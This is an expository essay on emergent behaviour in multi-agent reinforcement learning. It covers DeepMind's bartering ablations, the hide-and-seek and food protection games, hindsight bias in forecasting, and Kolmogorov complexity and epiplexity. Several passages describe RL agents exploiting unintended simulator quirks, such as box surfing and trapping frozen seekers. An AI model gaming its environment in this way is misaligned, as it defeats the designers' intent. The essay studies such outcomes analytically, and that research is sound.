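*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) reports a much longer set of ablations by DeepMind researchers, who trained agents as apple farmers and banana farmers. An apple farmer can always pick a ripe apple but has only a 5% chance per step of picking bananas, which it gets more reward for eating. The reverse is true for banana farmers. Both would gain from trade, but they get no reward for the exchange itself.

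Agents also become hungry. If an agent eats nothing for 30 steps, it loses one point per step until it eats again. When Johanson and colleagues removed this penalty, virtually all trade disappeared, even though agents trained with it had soon learned to avoid it almost entirely.

Agents discover trade by making offers at random, and an offer achieves nothing if the agent has no fruit in hand. Without hunger, agents ate fruit as soon as they picked it, and apple farmers spent most of their effort on picking bananas inefficiently. Hunger gave agents a reason to carry spare fruit of the kind they could easily pick, so their random offers could lead to trades.

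Johanson and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the hunger penalty and making it impossible for farmers to pick the other kind of fruit. Trade returned, though more slowly. So the penalty was necessary for trade when farmers could pick both kinds of fruit, but not when they could pick only one. An engineer who studied only the trained agents would probably not guess that the penalty mattered, because the agents hardly ever went hungry.

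The actions available for trading mattered just as much. In the standard version, agents choose from a list of offers, such as one apple for two bananas. The environment pairs compatible offers and swaps the goods at the same moment, so no agent can take fruit without giving some in return. Johanson and colleagues replaced these offers with simpler actions for dropping fruit on the ground or giving it to a neighbour. Trade was still possible, but the agents stopped using either action almost immediately. Johanson and colleagues acknowledge that the offer system is "a partial solution to the challenge of trading", and they think people would have learned to trade with the simpler actions.

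Smaller changes to the rules affected how agents traded. When the environment exchanged goods only if two offers were exact opposites, trade failed to develop in 4 of 14 settings. Where it did develop, the price usually stayed at one apple for one banana when one fruit was scarcer than normal, but usually moved in the expected direction when one was more plentiful than normal. When agents could also accept someone else's offer directly, they traded more. In all 14 settings of a second test, either the apple farmers or the banana farmers made all the offers while the others only accepted them, although the rules didn't require this division of roles.

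The learning algorithm also affected whether agents traded. Johanson and colleagues trained their agents with V-MPO. When they switched to an older algorithm, A2C, the agents did not learn to trade, and only eight of the sixteen ever scored above −970, the score of an agent that never moves or eats in a 1,000-step episode. A2C agents had usually managed some trade in earlier versions of the environment, which had smaller maps and fewer kinds of offer.

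Some agents went further and became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive. They were farmers in a neutral region between an apple-rich region and a banana-rich one, on a map where walls separated the two rich regions. These farmers became merchants only when the neutral region had few trees. None did with half or more of the usual number of trees, about half did with a quarter, and three out of four did with a tenth. With a quarter of the usual trees, apple merchants earned 22% more than apple farmers who only sold what they grew, and banana merchants earned 32% more than banana farmers who did the same.

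No merchants appeared on a map without walls, even when prices differed between regions. Trading for profit was possible there but may not have been worthwhile. Merchants on the walled map with a tenth of the trees earned less on average than the worst-paid role on the map without walls.

### The shape of a tool

The trading and language experiments changed what agents could do with each other. Nguyen and Choe (2020), in *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use in a Reaching and Dragging Task*, changed the shape of a tool. An object starts out of a simulated arm's reach, and the arm has to drag it to the bottom of an arena with a tool shaped like a T, an L or an I.

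The trained agent succeeded in 62% of episodes with the T, 50% with the L and 45% with the I, which has no hook to keep the object from slipping away. With the I, it compensated by making a wide sweep in 71% of successful episodes and by hitting the object like a ball in 11%. It threw the I in another 11%, but never threw the T. Hitting and throwing each account for only five of these episodes.

The object's position also mattered. When the hook of the L pointed away from an object high in the arena, the agent usually moved the tool around to hook it from the other side. When the object was low, the agent usually pulled it down with the straight part of the tool.

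The agent is explicitly rewarded for reaching the tool, grasping it and touching the object with it, so the experiment cannot show that tool use arises without a reward for it. It does show that a tool's shape can influence how an agent uses it under a single reward. Nguyen and Choe suggest that throwing was possible because success did not require the agent to keep hold of the tool. They trained the same agent on all three tools, so the results show how one policy adapts to different shapes. An agent trained only with the I-shaped tool might have found other techniques.

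### Recent comparisons

*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) tests another part of the environment, what agents can perceive, in a game of pursuit and evasion. The researchers hid parts of the observation, retrained the policy and tested it on 20 random seeds. Agents still coordinated when they could not perceive which way their neighbours were facing, but coordination disappeared when they could not perceive where others were relative to themselves.

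A simple reward can produce more complex behavior when agents have opponents. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained some drones to win races against each other and others to make progress along a course alone. The competing drones learned to overtake and block, and they outperformed the others, especially when there were obstacles. Both groups trained in the same simulator with the same hardware and random variation, but the reward and the presence of opponents changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The drones that trained alone also had no opponents to block, so they could not have learned to do it.

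*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* isolates a change in the reward more clearly. Pairs of agents can cooperate, which costs c and gives the other agent b. Normally they gain by refusing. The researchers then counted the other agent's payoff as part of an agent's own reward, multiplied by h, the share of their artificial genes that the two have in common. Cooperating now changes an agent's reward by

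hb − c

which is positive when c/b is less than h. If b is 2 and c is 1, agents should cooperate with anyone who shares more than half of their genes. The trained agents followed this rule closely, and without the added term they all refused to cooperate. Here, however, the designers practically wrote cooperation into the reward, so this is closer to ordinary specification than to the implicit kind.

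Behaviour can depend on the environment even without an explicit reward. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) describes populations that evolve in simulated worlds without a stated objective. Larger worlds and richer senses both contributed greatly to sophisticated behaviour. The researchers checked that the patterns in larger worlds were not simply an effect of averaging over more individuals.

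### Whether, how and how fast

The experiments suggest that each kind of design choice has more than one kind of effect. The table gives examples, with blanks where these studies contain no clear case.

| Choice | Changes whether a skill appears | Changes its form | Changes its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordances | Farmers trade with offers but not by dropping or giving fruit | Hiders take ramps indoors if they cannot lock them | Individual locks slow the hide-and-seek agents down |
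| Physics and other rules | Requiring exactly opposite offers prevents trade in some settings | Under the same requirement, the price usually stays at one for one even when a fruit is scarce | |
| Reward | Removing the hunger penalty stops trade | Food in the middle of the floor attracts forts | Without the penalty, restricted farmers still trade, but start later |
| Variety | Without random walls, hide-and-seek has fewer stages | Lone hiders carry shields instead of building | |
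| Learner | Farmers that learn through A2C do not trade | An answerer without memory, limited to four symbols, uses a compositional language | Sharing one policy speeds up hide-and-seek |
| Scale | With small batches, hiders do not learn ramp defence | | Large batches shorten training time |

The evidence is weakest for choices about physics. OpenAI's researchers did not report testing a version of hide-and-seek where agents could push themselves only while touching the floor. The rules strongly imply that box surfing would disappear in that version, but nobody has confirmed this by retraining the agents.

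The first column also combines two kinds of absence: behaviour that the world makes impossible, and behaviour that is possible but that the agents did not learn. If a world has no ramps, no agent can learn to use one, however long it trains. Farmers who can drop fruit can trade, but the 2022 agents did not learn to. Small batches and the restricted value function likewise left ramp defence possible, but that learner did not acquire it with that training budget.

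A better learner could acquire a skill that is hard to find, but not one that the environment makes impossible. *AgentGarten* is an early sign of this, since its agents used prior knowledge to skip much of the trial and error that hide-and-seek once required. Designers who want to prevent a behavior can therefore rely on a missing affordance for longer than on the behavior being hard to find. Observing that agents failed to learn a behavior tests only one learner with one training budget, and the next learner may succeed in the same environment.

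## Could the designers have foreseen the tool use?

Ablations show what a skill depended on, but only after training. Before training, the hide-and-seek team predicted some of the agents' strategies and missed others. In one variant of the game, they expected a strategy that never appeared.

### What the team expected

OpenAI's researchers set up the game to see how competition would drive agents to find and use tools, according to Quanta Magazine. They therefore intended tool use in general, although they did not reward it. They also predicted that the agents would chase, hide and build forts, and they were not surprised when agents used ramps or defended against them.

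*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports that the researchers believed ramp defence would be the last stage, since locking the ramps seemed to take away the seekers' only tool, but about 270 million episodes later the seekers were riding boxes.

| Status | Behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Running, chasing and hiding | Quanta Magazine reports the prediction |
| Predicted | Fort building | Quanta Magazine reports the prediction |
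| Unclear | Ramp use and ramp defence | They "didn't surprise" the team, but there is no report of a prediction |
| Unpredicted | Box surfing | Bowen Baker: "We were not expecting that to happen" |
| Unpredicted | Surf defence | It came after what the team took to be the last stage |
| Unpredicted | Walling in the seekers, in the food protection game | The researchers call it "completely surprising to us" |
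| Wrongly predicted | No new strategy after ramp defence | Two more appeared |
| Wrongly predicted | Large forts around the food, in the food protection game | None appeared |

The "unclear" row matters because people can be unsurprised by something they didn't predict. For example, few people would be surprised by a neighbour's new bicycle, but hardly anyone would have predicted the purchase.

All of these statements date from after the training, and neither source cites a forecast that the team wrote down beforehand. Some of the researchers' expectations may also have come from earlier versions of the game. A note on contributions credits Baker with the initial environment, Ingmar Kanitscheider with the first tool-use results, and both with the final environment. If the work happened in that order, the people who settled the final rules had already watched agents use tools, and their expectation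 of forts would rest partly on that experience as well as on the rules.

The paper does make one forecast that others can still test, which is that strategies in this world "likely will not surpass the six modes presented". The researchers had earlier expected the fourth stage to be the last, and they were wrong. This forecast would also be wrong if someone trained the agents for much longer, or with a better learner, and found a seventh strategy.

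### The food protection game

The team's clearest mistake came in a variant called the food protection game. Fifty food pellets are scattered over a central square with sides two thirds as long as those of the walled arena. Three hiders can use seven long boxes to keep two seekers away from the food.

In this game, nobody scores for seeing or for staying out of sight. Each pellet that a seeker collects earns every seeker 3 points, costs every hider 3 points and disappears for good. If the seekers collect n pellets, each hider's total is

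−3n

which lies between 0 and −150. An episode lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move in the first 100, everyone can move in the next 40, and only the seekers can move in the last 60. After the first 100 steps, hiders also receive a penalty of −1 when they are too close to the wall. The designers added this to keep them near the food.

The researchers wanted to encourage large and complex structures and expected the hiders to build a fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, after about 7 × 10¹⁰ samples of experience, the hiders learned to find the frozen seekers, push them into a corner and wall them in with long boxes.

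Two hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the third followed at a distance. The third then quickly grabbed a box to trap the seekers there, without blocking its team-mates' way out. The hiders even learned to use two boxes so that the seekers could not escape.

A rough calculation could have cast doubt on the large fort. In the game with moving food, hiders with eight long boxes managed to enclose a square one fifth as wide as the game area, but not one a quarter as wide. If the seven boxes in this game were about as long relative to the floor, the largest fort might also be about one fifth as wide as the game area. That is three tenths as wide as the food square, so the fort would cover (3/10)², or 9%, of the food. On average it would protect four or five pellets and save each hider about 14 points, while shutting in both seekers for the whole episode would save up to 150.

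The trap itself was harder to foresee. Seekers frozen during the preparation phase could not move themselves, but they were not fixed to the floor, so hiders could still push them. None of the six strategies in the main game exploits this, although walling in the seekers would presumably have helped hiders there too.

The researchers then varied the penalty for being near the wall.

| When the penalty applies | Experience needed | What the hiders do |
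|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ samples | One hider stays inside the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 7 × 10¹⁰ samples | All the hiders get out |
| Throughout the episode | 14 × 10¹⁰ samples | Hiders stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box |

The hiders learned to trap the seekers under all three penalties, so the trap was probably not an accident of one training run. Each extension of the penalty doubled the experience they needed to learn it. When the penalty applied throughout, they lost points for going up to the wall, so they used a box to push from further away.

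This game is better evidence than box surfing that designers can misjudge their own environment. The team hadn't thought of box surfing, whereas here the researchers designed the game to encourage a particular strategy, and the agents found a much better one under the same rules.

### Testing for surprise

Ronald and colleagues made surprise part of their test for emergence, the one that Langton's ant passes. The test has three conditions:

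- *Design*: a designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in one language.
- *Observation*: an observer who is fully aware of the design describes the system's overall behaviour, in another language.
- *Surprise*: the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer.

In hide-and-seek, the design language covers forces, positions, grabbing and locking, while "fort" and "surfing" belong to the observer's language. All the tool-use strategies therefore meet the first two conditions and differ only on the third.

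Forts fail the third condition because the team expected them, so under this test they are not emergent, even though the reward did not include a term for building them. Ramp use and ramp defence probably fail too, if the team's later account is accurate. Box surfing passes, at least at first. But people are easily surprised, and Ronald and colleagues judge surprise by how quickly it fades once the observer thinks about it. The surprise of box surfing fades quickly, because a seeker's ability to push itself while off the ground explains most of the trick, whereas Langton's ant remains puzzling for longer.

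Describing the trained hiders as "able to build shelters" can also mislead a forecaster, because it implies that they would learn to build one elsewhere faster than untrained agents. OpenAI's researchers tested this with a task in which the agent had to surround a fixed cylinder using three long boxes and five cubic boxes. Agents trained on hide-and-seek learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, and ended up with the same reward. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to be easily reused.

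Edmund Ronald and Moshe Sipper later divided surprise into three kinds in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*. Their example of "unsurprise" is an engineer who lays out a motel from prefabricated rooms and knows from established theory how the building will turn out. "Unsurprising surprise" stays within well-defined bounds. "Surprising surprise" takes the observer completely aback, and in engineering it is nearly always unwelcome.

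*Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) illustrates the middle kind with an imagined robot that clears rubbish from office floors at night. Its designer used artificial evolution to produce it, generating many candidates, keeping those that did best and varying them. The robot picks up 72% of the rubbish. The designer expected it to clean but cannot fully explain its strange routes. Ronald and Sipper compare this to planning one's own surprise party.

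Forts are a case of unsurprise. Box surfing is harder to classify because the researchers hoped agents would find unplanned uses for objects, but they also believed that no stages remained, and box surfing showed that they were wrong. The trap in the food protection game is closer to surprising surprise, because it replaced the structure that the researchers had designed the game to produce.

The bounds can also fail when the surroundings change. Ronald and Sipper imagine another example, in which a face scanner recognises 98.5% of faces in tests but only 2.3% on its first day at the entrance to city hall. The designer eventually works out that the lighting is different, but still cannot explain the failure in terms of the scanner's artificial neurons and can only retrain it on site.

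### A circuit that became a radio

OpenAI's researchers list box surfing among several cases where agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". In another, hiders shielded themselves with boxes while running away from the play area. The researchers cite a 2018 collection of anecdotes about the surprising creativity of digital evolution, by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and others.

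Artificial evolution can produce results whose form nobody would have guessed. Ronald and Sipper show an evolved bridge that is structurally stable but has no recognisable pillars, arches or cables. A designer who selects for stability can expect the surviving bridge to stand but may have no idea what it will look like.

When evolution works on physical hardware, the surroundings can also offer something that no designer listed. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program to breed an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, usually a sine wave. *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (Graham-Rowe, 2002) reports that they got a radio receiver instead. A receiver picks up a signal from outside rather than generating its own, but a test that examines only the output can reward either circuit.

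In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell treat the circuit as a case of evolution building a new sensor. They knew of only one earlier device of this kind, an electrochemical ear by the British cybernetician Gordon Pask. In a passage that FoAM's *adaptive machines* reproduces, they argue that both devices took shape in real environments, from parts that had no prescribed function and were sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. They conclude that only unconstrained physical systems in the real world can construct novel sensors.

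A hide-and-seek agent observes only what the designers chose, so it will never start to hear the seekers coming, however useful that would be. This makes behavior easier to predict in a simulation than in a laboratory, because the agents can combine the rules in unexpected ways but cannot use anything outside them. The advantage is smaller than it seems, because the rules include every quirk of the physics simulator, and the agents exploited some that the designers had not intended.

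Evolved circuits can be hard to understand even after the fact. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes Bird and Layzell on the difficulty of working out how their circuits worked, including the ones that kept to the rules. Box surfing was hard to foresee, but because it is easy to explain in hindsight, people may think the designers should have expected it.

### Why the ramps look obvious now

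Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the classic experiments, which date from 1975. Students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event ended. Each of the other four groups read that a different outcome had occurred, so most of these groups received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

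One account described the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21.3% among students who did not know the result and 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made across the accounts, students who read that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

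The outcome the students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. The account said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, this sentence scored 5.78 among students who had read of a British victory, 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory, and 4.28 among those who had read of neither. Knowing the outcome may have a similar effect on readers of the hide-and-seek results. Readers who know how the seekers got into the forts will notice the two ramps at once in the list of objects, even though the list also includes boxes, walls and locks and gives no sign of which will matter.

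In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. They still rated its likelihood an average of 9.2 points too high, so the instruction made little difference. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome. Those who had been told an outcome overestimated how likely it had seemed to the others by 8.7 points.

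A fourth study comes closest to the situation of designers recalling what they expected. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not.

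The effect is real in these data but not enormous. Fischhoff also expressed it in odds, which are

p / (1 − p)

for an outcome with probability p. On average, learning that something had happened roughly doubled its odds, and the largest increase was by a factor of 3.5. Suppose that a researcher would have given box surfing a 5% chance before training, which is odds of 1 to 19. Doubling the odds raises the probability to about 10%, and multiplying them by 3.5 raises it to about 16%. By itself, a bias of that size would not make a remote possibility look obvious. It could more easily turn "ramp use is quite likely" into "ramp use was bound to happen".

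Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias*, a 2025 preprint by Seda and colleagues, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. When the researchers pooled all the comparisons, they found a small difference of 0.12 standard deviations. The other failure, from 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms, so the two failures may not be fully independent.

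*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes evidence for hindsight bias from many experimental and real-world settings, and notes that researchers in other disciplines have blamed it for problems in areas such as patent evaluation and safety engineering. Warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct what they knew earlier might work better.

Hindsight bias also affects how people judge scientific results. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, summarise a 1977 study in which Slovic and Fischhoff described experiments to two groups, telling one the results and asking the other to consider the same results as hypothetical. The group that was told the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to replicate. Having people explain how the opposite result could have happened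 reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication with 608 participants and a difference of 0.40 standard deviations.

Munnich and colleagues themselves found little evidence of the bias, first among 112 online workers and then among 166 psychology students. All participants had to explain an alternative outcome before they rated their surprise, and Munnich and colleagues speculate that this exercise may have removed the bias.

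Knowing that the game had ramps was not enough to predict whether seekers would use them. In one of OpenAI's ablations, which had no walls, single agents never learned to use ramps. A forecaster who reasoned "there are ramps, so seekers will climb them" would have been right about the main game but wrong about this one. To predict both results, the forecaster would also have had to foresee that lone hiders would use moving shields.

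Hindsight bias leads people to exaggerate what they foresaw, so the researchers' report that the first four strategies did not surprise them calls for some caution. Their admissions of surprise are more credible because they go against this bias, though a laboratory that wants attention for its agents has a reason to emphasise surprises.

### A forecast made beforehand

Ronald and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. They write that if emergence means a system departs from what an observer expected, researchers would want to document their expectations before declaring anything emergent. Researchers could use the same method to test whether a behaviour is foreseeable. OpenAI's researchers do not report such a test for hide-and-seek, but a fair one would not be hard to design.

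Forecasters would receive a complete written description of a new environment, including its objects, actions, physics, reward and episode length, but no videos or early results. The environment would have to be new because too many people have heard about box surfing. The forecasters could include the designers and experts who had no part in the project.

Each forecaster would first write down, without prompting, every strategy they expected. They would then receive a list of possible behaviours and give each one a probability. If they saw the list first, a question such as "Will seekers ride on boxes?" would reveal a strategy they were supposed to think of themselves. The list would also need plausible behaviours that never appear, like the large fort in the food protection game. Otherwise, forecasters could do well by giving every behaviour a high probability.

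After training with several random seeds, the organisers could score the probabilities with the Brier score. For a single run, this is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the behaviour appeared and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone had given the large fort around the food an 80% chance and the trap in the corner a 2% chance. Their score would be (0.64 + 0.96) / 2, or 0.80. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% to both would score 0.25. (The forecasts are made up, but they show how a confident misreading can be worse than ignorance.)

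The organisers would also have to decide how specific a correct forecast must be. "The hiders will keep the seekers from the food" describes both the large fort and the trap, so it does little to predict what the agents will do. "The hiders will push the frozen seekers into a corner" could only describe the trap. Judges who do not know the results should match the forecasts to behaviours, since people who know the results may read too much into a vague forecast.

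Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. The first would read the same description, learn the outcome and then state what they would have forecast without knowing it. The gap between their answers and the real forecasts would measure hindsight bias for this environment. The second group would control the agents by hand for an hour before forecasting. In hide-and-seek, a player who happened to climb onto a box, grab it and push forward would discover surfing at once.

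If most people who had seen only the rules listed forts and ramp use, there would be good reason to call those behaviours foreseeable. If they missed a behaviour that people found by playing for an hour, the designers could have foreseen it with little effort, even if none of them did. If the players missed it too, people might be able to discover it only by running the training.

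## Does fixing the environment fix the capability in advance?

A training run is a computation, so it produces the same policy if it is repeated with the same simulated world, learning algorithm, random seed and number of steps, whether or not anyone predicted what that policy would do. The best argument that designers settle every skill in advance combines this fact with a limit on how much information the finished policy can contain.

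### A short program that prints the policy

The Kolmogorov complexity of a bit string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because very few strings of that length can be printed by a much shorter program.

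Let π be the final policy, written out as the weights of its neural network. Then

K(π) ≤ K(E) + K(A) + K(s) + K(n) + c

- E is the environment: the simulator's code, including the reward and the starting conditions.
- A is the learning algorithm, including the design of the network and all its settings.
- s is the random seed.
- n is the number of training steps.
- c is the length of the few instructions that run A in E with seed s for n steps and print the result. It depends on the programming language but not on the other terms.

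The proof constructs a program that prints π by joining the shortest descriptions of E, A, s and n and adding instructions for using them. The shortest program that prints π can't be longer than this one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the general rule that a deterministic transformation f can add at most K(f) plus a constant to the complexity of its input.

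Some of the terms are tiny. A seed might take 64 bits. Hide-and-seek took around 458 million games to reach its last stage, and a number that size takes about 29 bits, plus a few to mark where it ends. The finished network can be much larger. Finzi and colleagues note that a few hundred bytes can hold the rules of chess, while the networks of the self-play program AlphaZero have tens of millions of parameters. At four bytes each, ten million parameters fill 40 megabytes, 100,000 times as much as 400 bytes of rules. The inequality implies that nearly all of that data is redundant, because a short program could regenerate it by repeating the training.

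The argument needs two qualifications. If training runs on many machines whose messages arrive in an unpredictable order, that order affects the result and has to count as part of s. If the agent starts with knowledge from earlier training, as in *AgentGarten*, its initial weights belong to A. K(A) may then be very large, and most of what the policy contains could come from outside the environment.

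Even without these complications, the environment is only one of four terms that determine what an agent learns. In the same environment, DeepMind's apple and banana farmers learned to trade under one learning algorithm but not under another. If the random seed isn't fixed, the environment and algorithm together determine only how likely each policy is, and the environment alone doesn't determine even that.

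The inequality also limits the length of the policy's description but doesn't determine which policy the agent learns. Up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different programs are 1,000 bits long, and a network that builds forts need not have a longer description than one that runs in circles. The computation determines the policy, so someone who knows only the lengths on the right-hand side can predict almost nothing about what the agent will do.

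### Perfect chess

The same reasoning applies to chess, with an uncomfortable result. Every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so in principle a computer can work backwards from the endings. If V(p) is the value of position p for White, then

V(p) = the largest V(q) when White is to move, and the smallest V(q) when Black is to move

where q ranges over the positions that one legal move can reach. This procedure, called minimax, fits in a short program. If it breaks ties by a simple rule, such as taking the first of the best moves in alphabetical order, it defines one perfect strategy, and

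K(perfect play) ≤ K(rules of chess) + K(minimax) + c

The rules of chess have always fixed what perfect play is, but nobody knows what it looks like, or even whether White wins with it. Finding it with minimax takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, as Finzi and colleagues point out, and no computer can finish the calculation for a standard board.

A behaviour can be "specified" in the sense that it follows from the rules, without anyone having intended it. For example, the rules of chess fix the best reply to every opening, including replies that no grandmaster or program has found. It would be absurd to conclude that the people who settled the rules foresaw or wanted those replies.

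The argument also gives no reason to expect one outcome of training over another, because it applies equally to all of them. Fort building, which the hide-and-seek team expected, and box surfing, which it did not, both follow from the code. Failures do too, since the farmers who never learned to trade had policies just as fixed as those of the farmers who did.

The rules of chess alone determine the best play, whoever is learning. What a particular program plays after a month of training also depends on its algorithm, its seed and when its makers stop training it. Hide-and-seek presumably has a best way to play too, and the agents' six strategies may be far from it. People who ask whether the environment "contained" box surfing may be asking whether the rules made it worth doing for any learner, or whether these agents were going to learn it in their particular training setup.

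### Deriving a behaviour only by running it

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale property of a system *weakly emergent* if it is determined by the system's rules and starting conditions, but we can derive it only by simulating the system. Weather in a simple computer model might qualify, because each step follows from the one before and no formula gives the hundredth day's weather without computing the previous ninety-nine days.

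Unlike Ronald and colleagues' test of surprise, Bedau's definition depends on whether a shortcut exists, and familiarity doesn't create one.

In hide-and-seek, the definition gives different answers for what agents can do and what they would learn to do. A patient reader could derive by hand that a seeker can ride a box, since this follows from two rules, one for pushing and one for grabbing. But it seems impossible to derive, without training some agents, that seekers would learn to ride boxes after about 380 million episodes and not before they used ramps. Even forts are weakly emergent in this second respect, because the team expected them without deriving them, and no calculation from the rules gives the 25 million episodes they take to appear.

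The definition's weak point is the word "only". For most systems, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, and failing to find one is not proof. A property that looks weakly emergent today may therefore turn out to have a formula.

### What a limited observer can extract

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a program that needs a billion years to run still counts as a description. Finzi and colleagues argue that this is why the theory implies, oddly, that AlphaZero's networks contain almost no information beyond the rules of the game. They propose a measure called *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, for observers with limited computation.

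Suppose an observer has to predict some data X and may use only programs that run within a time limit T. Among those programs, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first part, |P|, is the length of the program. The second is the average number of extra bits needed to record the data given the program's predictions. Epiplexity is the length of P*, and *time-bounded entropy* is the second part for P*. Roughly, epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

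Entropy and epiplexity can both be low, as in a string that alternates between 0 and 1. Coin flips have high entropy but close to zero epiplexity, because the best available program is a very short one that gives every outcome the same probability.

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible update rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. They trained neural networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates.

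| Rule | What it produces | Structure found | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeating patterns | Low | Low |
| 30 | Disorder that the networks could not predict | Low | High |
| 54 | Moving patterns that collide | High | Medium |

The descriptions of the three rules differ in length by at most a few bits, yet only one rule produced much that a network could learn. The length of an environment's description is therefore a very poor guide to how much there is to learn in it, which limits how useful the inequality is for hide-and-seek.

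A further experiment with rule 54 shows how the answer depends on the observer. Some networks had to predict the row after 64 updates directly, while others could write out intermediate rows first. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased, probably because they learned more about the moving patterns and how they collide. Past a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped. They had most likely found the short rule and now had enough computation to apply it step by step. Finzi and colleagues think such a drop is uncommon, because for most natural data no observer has enough computation for the brute-force solution.

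The forecasters of hide-and-seek resemble the networks with little computation. They could not simulate 458 million games in their heads, so they reasoned with concepts such as "fort" and "ramp", much as a network might track moving patterns instead of single cells. This explains how people can sometimes predict emergent behaviour without simulating it, and also why they miss things. A forecaster who lacks the concept "vehicle", for example, has no way to predict box surfing without a lot of computation.

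Finzi and colleagues argue that computation produced the information in AlphaZero's networks. They add that, with unlimited computation, the best strategy in chess contains little information. But they did not measure the epiplexity of games from self-play. Their chess data came from games between people on Lichess. Networks trained on records that listed the final position before the moves extracted more structure than networks trained on records that listed the moves first, and after further training they were better at judging which player had the better position. The case for self-play rests on an analogy with the automata, which is reasonable but untested.

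The theory does weaken the description-length argument in one important way. If the same kind of limit held for epiplexity, the structure in a program's output could exceed the program's length by at most a constant. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no such limit, even for an observer with more time than the program took to run, but they have not proved this. They do prove, on a standard assumption from cryptography, that epiplexity can grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the length of the data. For a million bits, the logarithm is only about 20, so the proven effect is far smaller than the one they suspect.

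Unlike an outside observer, a designer has the simulator's code. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the structure in simulated data can collapse for a learner who receives the simulator's code. But the code helps only an observer with enough compute to run it. For hide-and-seek, the relevant program is the whole training run, so the code doesn't help the designers unless they train the agents or find a shortcut.

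Designers also couldn't use a high epiplexity to predict what agents would learn. Epiplexity measures how much structure there is, regardless of what that structure is about. Two worlds could have the same epiplexity even if agents learn to build forts in one and trade fruit in the other.

### Planning with partial information

Computer scientists have proved that some questions about teams of agents cannot be answered efficiently in general. The best-known result concerns agents that share one reward and each see only part of the world. It appears in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), an online version of work about a decade older.

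The question is whether the agents have a joint policy that earns at least a given total reward within a given number of steps. A joint policy assigns each agent a rule for acting on its own past observations. How hard the question is depends on who sees what:

| Situation | Complexity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, full information | P-complete | A computer can answer in time that grows as a power of the problem's size |
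| One agent, partial information | PSPACE-complete | Probably no such method, though a modest amount of memory is enough |
| Two or more agents, partial information | NEXP-complete | Certainly no such method |

NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A problem is NEXP-complete if it is in NEXP and is at least as hard as every other problem there. NEXP provably contains problems outside P, so no method can solve the team problem efficiently in every case. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. That number is about 4 billion when n is 5 and has 309 digits when n is 10.

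Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a world for two agents. The puzzle asks whether square tiles of certain types can cover an n-by-n grid when only some types may lie next to each other. Each agent sees its own randomly chosen position on the grid and names a tile for it. If the two positions are the same, the tiles must match, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must be allowed next to each other. The agents receive 0 if they meet these conditions and −1 if they don't.

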